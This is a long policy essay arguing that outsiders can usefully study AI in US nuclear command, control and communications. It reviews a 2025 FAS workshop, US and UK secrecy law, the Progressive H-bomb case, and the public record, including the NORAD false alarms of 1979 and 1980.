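# Why AI and nuclear risk can be studied without classified access

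## Nuclear command systems, AI and the case for open study

Every state with nuclear weapons needs a way to detect an attack, decide how to respond, and send or withhold an order. The people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Governments keep much of the detail secret. Artificial intelligence (AI) is spreading through the military systems around NC3 and through NC3 itself, though outsiders can only partly establish how much NC3 uses it. The question of whether people without security clearances can say anything useful about the risks came up, almost in passing, at a workshop in Washington on 27 February 2025.

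Thirty people attended, including officials from the executive and legislative branches, academics, think-tank staff and funders. The whole day was unclassified. The host, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), published its account, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, in June 2025. Scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project founded FAS, a think tank, in 1945. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the event.

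The participants mostly found gaps. They knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to put AI into NC3, and no method for comparing such a proposal with a change that involves no AI. The FAS account uses the phrase "no known" guidance, since participants in an unclassified discussion could not rule out a secret procedure. Four of the five major nuclear powers had by then declared that humans should control nuclear decisions, but the participants saw no shared understanding of what this requires in practice. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still called for agreements that would turn the principle into operational safeguards.

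Some hope that AI will give the president more decision time, meaning the minutes between a warning of attack and the last moment at which an order could still take effect before impact. FAS noted that decision time "can be created through a variety of means", some riskier than others, and called this an area for broader conceptual work "both inside and outside of government" that "can be done outside the confines of classification".

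In context, the claim is fairly modest and covers only the comparison of ways to buy time. FAS did not claim that outsiders can assess a fielded system, and it wanted officials to do the conceptual work too. The thirty participants did not vote on the claim. The report's views are those of its authors, who state that participants do not necessarily share them.

The report also contains a good example of why this work should be done. One passage lists "reduced decision time" among the supposed benefits of AI, while another gives enhancing decision time as the goal. Both make sense if the first means the time that staff and machines use and the second means the time left for the president. But reducing the first does not always increase the second. Software that sorts sensor data a minute sooner gives the president an extra minute, whereas software whose confident output pushes everybody to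 decide a minute sooner leaves the president with less time, which some participants feared. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the US nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes this line as a sign of growing momentum. It is not clear which of the two effects STRATCOM had in mind, and researchers can ask without access to classified documents.

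### What NC3 has to do

The United States has more than 3,700 nuclear weapons, and its nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) must meet what specialists call the "always/never" requirement. A valid order from the president, or the president's legal successor, must always get through, even during an attack, and no weapon may ever go off without such an order. These two demands can conflict, because an extra check that guards against misuse may also delay a lawful order.

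Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson of FAS, in a paper that participants read before the workshop, divide the work into five functions, which they take from a 2019 report by Jeffrey Larsen:

- Situation monitoring: collecting intelligence, warning of an attack and assessing it, and keeping track of the readiness of friendly and hostile forces.
- Planning: drawing up war plans in advance, so that leaders spend fewer minutes on them in a crisis, and adapting the plans if a crisis comes.
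- Decision-making: leaders assess the situation, confer with one another and consider whether to use nuclear weapons.
- Force management: assigning, maintaining and supporting the weapons and the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them, training the crews, and ordering forces to disperse.
- Force direction: sending accurate orders to strike, or to stop.

Many separate programmes carry out these functions. FAS puts the number at "over 200" in one place and "over 250" in another. The two counts may not cover quite the same things, so the lower figure is safer.

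The participants worried about AI more in some of these areas than in others. Maintenance raised little concern, since few people object to software that predicts when a part will fail. They ranked planning, targeting and decision support as higher risk. They placed early warning among the "low-stakes" uses, apparently because the software there only merges streams of data. That label is hard to accept given an incident described in the same FAS report. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided on his own judgment not to report an attack.

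Their general rule holds up better than the sorting. AI is most useful where stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and a person can check the output. The danger grows as fewer of these conditions are met.

### Kinds of AI and the public evidence of their use

"AI" here covers at least three kinds of software. Rule-based systems follow if/then instructions that people wrote, so the same input always gives the same output and an engineer can trace why. Security planners have historically preferred these systems for nuclear work, according to Mishra and Reiner. Predictive systems learn from data to classify objects, spot anomalies or make forecasts, and they can behave in ways their designers did not foresee. Generative systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce new text, images or sound. These categories increasingly overlap, because AI agents that carry out multi-step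 tasks combine prediction with generation.

Claims about AI in nuclear command depend on what the speaker means by AI. The FAS summary of the discussion counts rule-based software as "classic AI", whereas the paper by Wolfsthal and Stephenson mostly keeps the word for systems that learn from data. AI has been in nuclear command for decades under the broader definition, but each use needs its own evidence under the narrower one.

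The best evidence concerns early warning. Missile-warning systems apply rules to data from space-based and ground-based sensors, identify a launch and its trajectory, and pass the result to human operators for validation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) likewise describes the current US systems as semi-automated, citing a Space Force fact sheet. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, also has a tool called Pathfinder. It merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that previously sat in separate systems, according to Mishra and Reiner, who draw on press reports from 2021. FAS adds, without naming programmes, that US commands have for years used narrow AI tools for signals intelligence and early warning, both inside and outside NC3.

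Work in progress shows what the military wants, though not necessarily what it has. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, reducing false tracks. Agahi writes about what this could do if it succeeds. A more ambitious project reached the bidding stage in September 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) asks commercial firms for software that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats, within five seconds of the data's arrival and preferably within two. The alerts should work whether an analyst handles each one, a human supervises, or the workflow is automated, as Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify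 space and missile threats* (2026) also reported. The call concerns missile threats in general, so we can only guess, though reasonably, that the software will one day feed nuclear command.

Much of what is said beyond this is inference. Mishra and Reiner describe computer vision that follows mobile launchers, language software that reads diplomatic messages for signs of escalation, and analytics that predict nuclear threats, in places as if all of it were already in service. Their footnotes there cite general explainers, academic papers and think-tank reports, not official records. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, from June 2026, uses government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements to argue that the AI behind recent US strikes on Iran is on its way into the nuclear arsenal. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute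 wrote in February 2026 that both the United States and China showed signs of deeper integration, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. These sources give respectable grounds for suspicion, but they do not show which component a model sits in or what it may do there.

Official statements from 2026 are too general to show whether AI is being integrated into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Admiral Richard Correll, STRATCOM's commander, told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon is modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, but the summary in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* lists these separately, without placing the AI inside NC3. In a remark in GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*, he linked AI to command and control somewhat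 more directly, listing it among the fields in which the first nation to master AI responsibly would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage".

Scharre and Depp (2026), two defence analysts who have followed the subject for years, judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continues. In 2025, FAS could not tell from public reporting whether any generative system operated inside NC3, and none of these later statements settles the question.

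### The claim in parts

FAS gave no argument for its remark about classification. Four premises would support it, and it helps to consider them separately because any one could be false even if the others are true.

One reason is that the functions of NC3 are public. The five in the list above come from unclassified documents, and the Pentagon publishes a handbook that covers nuclear command. Anyone who knows that one part of the system warns of attacks and another transmits orders can ask what a false output would do in each, without knowing which computers they use. The list of functions shows where AI could be used, but not how those functions are connected.

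Another reason is that AI's main weaknesses show up in systems anyone can test. FAS lists the familiar ones: learning systems need huge amounts of data, tiny changes to an input can fool them, attackers can poison the training data, even experts often cannot explain an output, language models state falsehoods, and performance drops when conditions differ from those in training. The last is a problem for nuclear work because nobody has data from a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, warned in his paper for the workshop about language models being trained on crisis scenarios they generated to fill that gap. This argument assumes that military systems share the faults of public ones, which seems likely where both use the same methods, and much less so for rule-based software written for one purpose.

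The third premise, that many policy questions compare options and the answers do not depend on secret figures, is the closest to what FAS wrote. FAS recommended that before adopting AI, officials check whether a change in doctrine, a reorganisation or some simpler technology would bring the same benefit at lower risk. A doctrine that never required a decision within minutes would give decision-makers more time without any software, and people can argue for or against it without knowing how fast a particular radar processes its data. Still, the outcome of some comparisons would depend on a specific figure. Hardly anyone would accept new risks for an AI tool that saved the president ten seconds, but many might if it saved ten minutes.

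Finally, much of the expertise in AI is outside government. STRATCOM more or less conceded this in 2025 when it told Congress that it needed data scientists with expertise in AI, and the Defense Innovation Unit's call is addressed to commercial companies. But STRATCOM wanted those people to work "across multiple classifications". The obvious way to fix a shortage of cleared experts is to clear more of them, which would do nothing for open study. Outside expertise therefore supports the case for open study only if many good researchers cannot get a clearance or do not want one, or if they do better work when other researchers can read it and find the mistakes.

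A skeptic can accept most of this and still object that the risk depends on details of integration that outsiders cannot see. *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026) provides much of the material for this objection. Shanahan, a retired general, thinks the most consequential dangers may come more from AI that changes what commanders believe and how quickly they act than from AI with direct authority over weapons. These dangers arise when systems inside and around the nuclear enterprise interact, and general debates about AI and nuclear weapons can obscure them. He therefore separates nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible, since AI can affect the two very differently. But Shanahan was not arguing for secrecy. He said that these interactions are not well understood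 today, presumably even by people with clearances, and that many of them occur in conventional military systems outside NC3.

The FAS report further supports the objection. The participants' rule for telling safe uses from dangerous ones depends on whether real data exist and whether a person has time to check an output. These facts are specific to each installation, so applying the rule to a real programme requires inside knowledge. Wolfsthal points out that even the wording and colour of a box on a screen could sway a decision. The same event might appear as a green "missile fueling identified" or a flashing red "missile launch preparation detected", and outsiders do not get to see the screen.

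A calculation with invented numbers shows how shared software can weaken the protection that a second sensor provides. Suppose that two sensors each produce a false alarm in one crisis out of a hundred, and that they fail independently. Both will be wrong in one crisis out of ten thousand, so an operator who waits for the second sensor before believing the first has good protection. Now suppose that both feed the same AI software, which makes a phantom missile appear in both channels in one crisis out of a thousand. The chance of a double false alarm becomes about eleven times as high, although neither sensor has changed and the operator still sees two confirmations. Anyone can do this calculation without classified access, but they would need access to find out whether the real sensors share such software and how often it fails.

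## What the secrecy rules cover and whom they bind

Two systems of secrecy apply to nuclear information in the United States. The first, set by presidential executive order, covers information that belongs to the government. The second, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act, covers information about nuclear weapons and the material for them, even when it is worked out by someone who has never dealt with the government. Most facts about AI in NC3 would fall under the executive order, which restricts outsiders less than people often assume.

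### Classification by executive order

The current rules come from *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009). Any president can replace such an order, but this one was still in force in August 2026, when the head of the office that oversees classification described it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the rules.

An official must meet four conditions to make information secret. The official must hold "original classification authority", which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and people whom they or the president designate. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or paid for it. The information must concern one of eight listed subjects. Finally, the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify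 or describe the damage. The information is Confidential if the expected damage is not classed as more severe, Secret if it is "serious" and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". An official in significant doubt about the need for secrecy is supposed to leave the information unclassified.

Nearly any technical fact about NC3 fits at least one of the listed subjects, which include military plans and weapons systems, cryptology, the development and use of weapons of mass destruction, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems". Whether a fact can be classified therefore depends mainly on the harm test, which the same official applies. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* relays an Air Force notice from August 2026 that put the number of officials with original classification authority in the hundreds. People who quote or summarise a secret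 in a new document don't need that authority, because they only carry the existing marking forward.

A clearance alone does not entitle someone to see classified information. Obama required a favourable decision on the person's eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", which he defined as needing the information to carry out or assist an authorised government function. A professor who kept a clearance from an old job and wants to write a book about AI in early warning would normally not meet the need-to-know requirement. Agencies can waive that requirement for historical research and for some former senior officials.

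The Pentagon also marks some nuclear command material Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information (NC2-ESI), a label that replaced an older one for the nuclear war plan. This handling restriction is added to an ordinary classification level and further limits who may see a document. The order lets a few cabinet-level officials set up "special access programs", which likewise confine exceptionally vulnerable secrets to a small group. These restrictions create no new duty for outsiders, but they weaken the usual alternative to open study, which is to clear more experts. An AI specialist with a Top Secret clearance may know no more about the most sensitive parts of NC3 than one with no clearance.

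### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act restricts certain nuclear information by default. According to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, Congress used the first version, in 1946, to continue the rigid controls of the wartime bomb project. The Act's main category, Restricted Data, covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category.

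Because the Act's definition covers "all data", information within it is secret until an official releases it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". Under the executive order, by contrast, information is public until an official makes it secret. The Energy Department's current rule, in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), presumes that new information within the Act's definition is classified until the department's Director of Classification decides otherwise. The rule applies to "any person" who generates information that might be Restricted Data. If a physicist worked out a new weapon design at home, the government would therefore regard it as secret even though no official had seen it.

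Read literally, the definition would also cover much ordinary writing, since an essay on nuclear strategy contains data of a sort on the "utilization" of atomic weapons. Several provisions narrow it. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that information from a private person with no government contract is Restricted Data, and the decision must be in writing. An earlier edition of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013), also required the department to announce any such decision in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. If new information appears in a subject the government has already declassified, the Director may consider classifying it unless it has spread widely in the open literature. Congress also wrote a preference for openness into the Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, officials are to encourage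 the spread of technical information to allow the "free interchange of ideas and criticism", so far as this is consistent with defence and security.

Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still classified. It is information that the Energy and Defense Departments jointly removed from the Restricted Data category because it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and ordinary defence secrecy can protect it. Weapon storage locations are a standard example, and some facts about nuclear command probably belong here too. The practical difference from the executive order is that federal regulations (eCFR) rule out automatic declassification for both Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data. An official who classifies information under the order must set an end date, by default ten years away and usually no more than twenty-five.

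Some controls also cover unclassified nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Energy Department restrict Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, such as the security measures at a plant that handles weapons material, and a separate statute gives the Defense Department a similar power. These controls mostly protect sites and materials from theft and sabotage. Research on how leaders would use an AI warning tool seldom involves the information they restrict.

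### Who can break the rules

Whether a rule matters to an outside researcher depends on whom it can punish. Two sections of the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Receipt of Restricted Data*, set out the crimes involving Restricted Data. The table lists them beside the sanctions in Obama's order and two provisions of the espionage statutes.

| Act | Who can commit it | State of mind required | Heaviest penalty |
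|---|---|---|---|
| Breaching the executive order | Government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees | Knowing, wilful or negligent | Dismissal, loss of access or other administrative sanctions |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to someone without authorisation | Present and former officials, soldiers, contractors and licensees; anyone who conspires to pass it on or receive it | Knowing, or having reason to know, that the data are restricted and the recipient unauthorised | Fine of $12,500 |
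| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it, "lawfully or unlawfully" | Reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Ten years in prison; life if that was the intent |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison |
| Passing on national defence information (18 U.S.C. 793) | Anyone who has it | Wilful; for information as opposed to documents, also reason to believe it could cause such injury or help | Ten years in prison |
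| Publishing classified information about codes and ciphers (18 U.S.C. 798) | Anyone | Knowing and wilful | Ten years in prison |

The executive order binds people who work for the government or receive its money. This includes grantees, such as academics with Pentagon research grants, even if they have never held a clearance. Nondisclosure agreements also continue to bind former officials, many of whom must submit their writing for review before publication. A researcher with private funding and no past in government is outside the order and could be taken to court only under a statute.

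The espionage statutes are older than the classification system, and section 793 covers information relating to the national defence whether or not it is classified. Prosecutors have used these laws against outsiders. They charged two pro-Israel lobbyists in 2005 but later dropped the case, and Julian Assange of WikiLeaks pleaded guilty in 2024. All three had obtained secrets from insiders. An analyst who works only from public material can rely on a strong precedent, *United States v. Heine* (1945). In that case, a federal appeals court threw out the espionage conviction of a man who had gathered facts about the American aircraft industry from magazines, books and conversations and sent them to Germany. The court held that the law did not cover information that anyone could lawfully get.

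The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) bars people with authorised access to atomic secrets from confirming or expanding on the accuracy of classified information that has become public. An outside analyst who publishes a correct estimate may therefore never hear from insiders that it is correct.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government tried to stop an outsider, the freelance writer Howard Morland, from publishing what he had worked out about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had written "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. The article ran to 3,350 words, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*. The government offered to rewrite it without the Restricted Data, but the magazine refused. Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction later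 that month.

The two sides disagreed about how much of the article was already public. In affidavits that the magazine printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, its witnesses said the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript and argued that competent scientists could infer it from open sources. The physicist Hans Bethe, for the government, said that the public literature did not contain the manuscript's design concepts. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, sided with Bethe. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He favored an injunction because a mistaken one would damage press freedom but could be corrected later by a judge, while mistakenly refusing one might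 contribute to a nuclear war.

Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said in a talk archived by MPR (1979), a Minnesota radio network, that the Milwaukee Sentinel had sent a reporter to public libraries for a week, and that the reporter had written his own article on thermonuclear weapons without contacting the magazine. Knoll's lawyers had told him that the court order barred him from even saying whether the article was accurate. Other newspapers then published the information and the government gave up, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. By then the restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The Progressive published Morland's article that November.

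Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allows officials to treat a private citizen's ideas as secret from birth. The government had also argued that it could censor public-domain information if compiling it created an immediate and irreparable danger. Warren did not have to test that argument on its own, because he found that the article contained concepts that were not public. No court decided whether Morland had committed a crime.

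Warren's reasoning helps the case for open study, even though he ruled against the magazine. He did so partly because he saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details of bomb construction for an informed debate about nuclear policy. FAS, which hosted the 2025 workshop on AI, made a similar argument in a brief to the court. It urged the two sides to settle, and warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, might one day produce knowledge too dangerous to publish while raising policy questions that badly needed public discussion.

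Morland and Knoll wanted to show that government secrecy gave the public a false sense of security, and their best evidence was that a freelance writer could work out the secret. The technical details were therefore part of their argument about whether secrecy works, a point Warren never quite answered. A similar problem could arise with AI, because someone who claims that a public model can deduce facts about nuclear command will have trouble proving it without publishing those facts.

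### When public facts add up to a secret

Researchers who combine information from open sources often worry about compilation. Under Obama's order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not and that connection meets the usual tests for classification. For example, a table matching contractors to sites could be classified even if separate lists of the contractors and sites are not.

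Suppose a private analyst works out from budget lines, job advertisements and contract notices that a particular NC3 programme uses machine learning. If an Air Force employee compiled the same material at work, an official could classify it as Secret. The official could not classify the analyst's notes, because the order defines "information" as something that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. The notes could be classified if the analyst did the work under a government contract or grant. Contractors and grantees who produce something they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has thirty days to decide.

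The Atomic Energy Act has no such ownership test, so an outsider who combines published fragments into a working account of a warhead is in a much weaker legal position. The current Energy Department rule allows classification by compilation, and the government made essentially the same argument in the *Progressive* case. It is unclear how far that argument would hold up in court. However, research on AI in nuclear command rarely needs to deal with warhead design, and on other subjects *Heine* supports the outsider's position.

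### Britain

British law sets different limits. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, an outsider who receives defence information leaked by an official or contractor can commit a crime by passing it on, if the disclosure is damaging and the outsider had reason to know this. The maximum sentence is two years, and the Act contains no public interest defence. Because the offence requires a leak, it does not apply to conclusions a researcher reaches independently from published sources. The National Security Act 2023 protects information that the government could reasonably be expected to restrict, whether or not it has done so, and the penalty can be life imprisonment. But prosecutors must show both a link to a foreign power and a purpose that the person knew, or should have known, was prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. Neither Act stops a British academic from arguing about how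 much authority a machine should have, and US law does not prevent such arguments either.

### Four questions

The general principles of how a warhead works have been in textbooks for decades, but the design details are Restricted Data, which is secret even if no one has marked it so. The law restricts people who have never held a clearance more tightly on these details than on anything else, and it makes little difference whether they stole the details or calculated them.

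The government owns the method for authenticating a launch message, and the executive order lists cryptology among the subjects it covers. The NC2-ESI marking probably covers the method too. An outsider can discuss in general terms why a launch order needs authentication, and can guess at methods. Publishing leaked details of a real cipher would risk prosecution under section 798, but those details aren't needed for any policy debate about AI.

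A warning system's error rate is a harder case, because knowing it would be so useful. The current rate is a fact about the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of a military system, so an official can classify it. The order forbids classifying information to hide administrative errors or prevent embarrassment, but a false alarm may both embarrass a command and show an enemy where the system is weak, and the official can cite the second reason alone. Outsiders can ask for a declassification review, though the appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, according to ISOO. They can also make their own estimates from publicly known incidents. The government cannot classify such an estimate under the order, even if it is right.

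The law restricts information, but whether AI should advise a president is a matter of judgment about what a president ought to rely on, who should answer for a mistake, and how much risk is worth a few extra minutes. The government does not control the answer. A secret figure could change someone's mind, and if officials used such figures in a memorandum on the question, they could classify it Top Secret. Anyone without a clearance could still publish the opposite conclusion.

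## What is publicly known about nuclear command systems

Plenty of public material covers US nuclear command, but much less covers any other country's. Even the US material explains the purpose of the system's parts far better than how well they work.

### What each kind of source can establish

The usual starting point is the Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook*. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, takes from it a list of five elements: personnel, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications. The handbook is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants NC3 to do, but not of whether the system does it. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, has its own short guide, but it quotes the Pentagon on the purpose of NC3, so agreement between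 the guide and the handbook would not be independent confirmation.

Auditors who work for Congress can read classified files and then publish unclassified reports. These reports are the best public source on faults in nuclear command systems, although congressional committees choose what the auditors examine, and the findings go out of date.

A budget request shows that a department wants a certain sum for a named programme, and a contract shows that it agreed to buy something. Neither shows that the product works or that anyone uses it. For example, The New Republic reports that Rhombus, an AI company, won a $200 million Air Force contract for a platform for "strategic decision making". The contract's description, as the magazine quotes it, doesn't mention nuclear command or identify the office that will run the software. The magazine also reports that a Rhombus product made about 32,000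 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000 right, or 78 percent. We can't tell whether this is impressive without knowing what the predictions were about and how often a simple guess would have been correct.

Commanders' testimony is more direct, but they usually testify when seeking funding from Congress. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, quotes General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, telling senators in 2019 that in 27 months he had never lost contact with the nuclear force. Hyten added that he could not "effectively explain" why the system was so reliable, because engineers had built it fifty years earlier with many different pathways. His claim about contact covers only peacetime. His admission that he could not explain the system's reliability is more valuable, since a commander has little to gain by making it. According to Saltini and colleagues, STRATCOM's 2025 statement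 to Congress was the first with a section on NC3 and AI, and it described AI as "central" to modernisation. This establishes STRATCOM's policy, but not what AI, if any, has been installed.

Retired officers can speak more freely, but their knowledge becomes outdated. General Kevin Chilton, who ran STRATCOM until 2011, said in 2023 that he lacked "enough current information" to assess the existing network. Hayes treats this remark as the same admission that Hyten made, but it reflects Chilton's limited access after twelve years away and is weak evidence about the network.

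Released archival documents are more candid than testimony because officials wrote them for one another at the time. Governments usually release them decades later and can withdraw them again. The State Department, for example, removed 15 pages from an official history it had already published. The pages covered Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that may have alarmed Soviet leaders. The department said it did not have to give public notice, according to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*.

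### Warning, decision support and targeting

The IST primer uses most of these sources to describe three parts of NC3, so it is a good test of how much they reveal. It acknowledges having "inferred" the main function of several subsystems and "connected the dots" on AI.

Saltini and colleagues' account of nuclear command systems is best supported where it covers warning. The warning software raises an alert when sensor data pass preset thresholds, and in the United States, they write, at least two independent sensor systems must detect a threat first. Much of their account is based on military fact sheets, an official handbook and an audit report, though the details of particular radars and satellites come largely from the companies that make them. A manufacturer's page is useful for learning what a radar is supposed to do, but it is a poor source on the radar's error rate.

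Decision support is harder to describe. The primer lists software that assesses threats, tracks the readiness of forces, presents options to leaders and composes emergency messages once a person has decided. According to the primer, none of it launches weapons on its own. But for the software that presents options, the primer refers readers to a Pentagon group concerned with physical security, and its sources on simulation tools and displays include papers from 2000 and 2004. These papers describe what military planners wanted from such software at the time, but not what a commander would see on a screen today.

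The account of targeting mostly describes what might be possible. It relies on a Navy concept for a network of undersea sensors, a 2012 paper from the Naval War College and a 2021 think-tank study. It also cites the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which names "adaptive nuclear planning" as a function of NC3, and interprets this as a move towards AI tools that would continuously re-rank strike options. The word "adaptive" is weak evidence for that interpretation, because staff officers can adapt plans too, and the list of NC3 functions that FAS took from a 2019 report already included adapting plans in a crisis.

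BAE Systems doesn't mention AI in describing a Navy data link it is developing, but Saltini and colleagues think the next version will "likely" include it, given what STRATCOM has said it wants. They also call it "highly likely" that advanced AI is already being integrated into NC3, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to work with the national nuclear laboratories. Those laboratories research weapons and nuclear security but don't run the command system, so the agreements are weak evidence about it. The conclusion may still be right, since STRATCOM's own statements also support it.

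### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The public record is strongest on a few incidents more than four decades ago, when NORAD's computers sent out false warnings of Soviet attacks.

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. After six minutes the satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate.

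*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), states that "test scenario data" inadvertently entered the live warning computers. In the more familiar version of the story, which the Union of Concerned Scientists also tells, a technician put a training tape into a live computer by mistake. Both may be true, since a tape can hold test data. But the familiar version suggests one person's slip, while GAO's account points to a management failure, because NORAD had been testing software on the same system that was monitoring for an attack. The remedy, a separate test facility that cost $16 million, fits GAO's version better.

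Recollections of the incident are less reliable, and it may not have happened at night. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. and told of some 250 missiles. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes the passage, which Gates based on what Brzezinski had told him. That number is far below 1,400. The call to Brzezinski may have come during the next incident, which began at 2:26 a.m. William Odom, the aide who supposedly woke him, monitored the conference call for that incident.

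That next incident, on 3 June 1980, is much better documented. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated it for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe it almost minute by minute:

1. A display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more.
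2. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The SAC duty controller nevertheless sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
3. The display cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard. Then SAC's screen showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's command centre received a warning of submarine-launched ones.
4. The duty officer at the Pentagon called the command posts into conference, and then convened a more senior conference to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack.
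5. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off anyway, because the senior conference had set its preparations in motion.

The crews caught the error within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers on the displays jumped about in a way they would not in a real attack, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. The crews could check the sensor data directly because the satellites and one of the radar systems sent it straight to all four main command posts, as well as through NORAD.

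The cause was a faulty chip, which GAO later priced at 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what their system was sending. On 6 June they ran the same configuration again to find the fault. It recurred, and SAC's crews went back to their aircraft and started the engines a second time.

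NORAD then changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack, added software to check outgoing messages, and gave its command post a display of what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bomber force. The June 1980 incident is a correction to the primer's rule about two sensor systems, because crews started their engines when no sensor had detected an attack, even though the principle of checking satellites against radars already existed.

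The Senate committee's chairman asked for the investigation on 20 June 1980, and Senators Hart and Goldwater delivered classified and unclassified versions of their report on 9 October. GAO's audit followed in May 1981, after a House committee asked whether the rules for buying computers were to blame. Hart and Goldwater had complained that those rules guaranteed obsolete equipment, but GAO found no link between the rules and the false alarms or the delays in NORAD's computer programme. It blamed the delays on fragmented management and on an order to use standard military computers that did not suit the job. The public could therefore compare two official inquiries and see where they disagreed.

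The senators also reported that operators held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America, and 69 in the first half of 1980. Over the same eighteen months, operators held 3,703 routine conferences, which mostly dealt with harmless launches, natural phenomena and changes to the sensors. The senators counted only four incidents that led to the more senior "threat assessment" conference, while GAO counted five by including 6 June. No one had ever convened the final-stage conference, which brings in the president. NORAD's spokesmen thought that computers or communications equipment produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

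These figures are close to error rates, which an official could classify today. Publishing them did not settle how dangerous the incidents were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war, since people had correctly evaluated the false data. GAO thought the warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Defense Secretary Harold Brown privately told Carter that the situation was "very serious", though he expected "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis if there was another false alert. These judgements are partly about different risks. The risk of an immediate launch was low, but repeated false alarms may frighten an adversary who sees bombers starting up, or lead operators to ignore the warning system.

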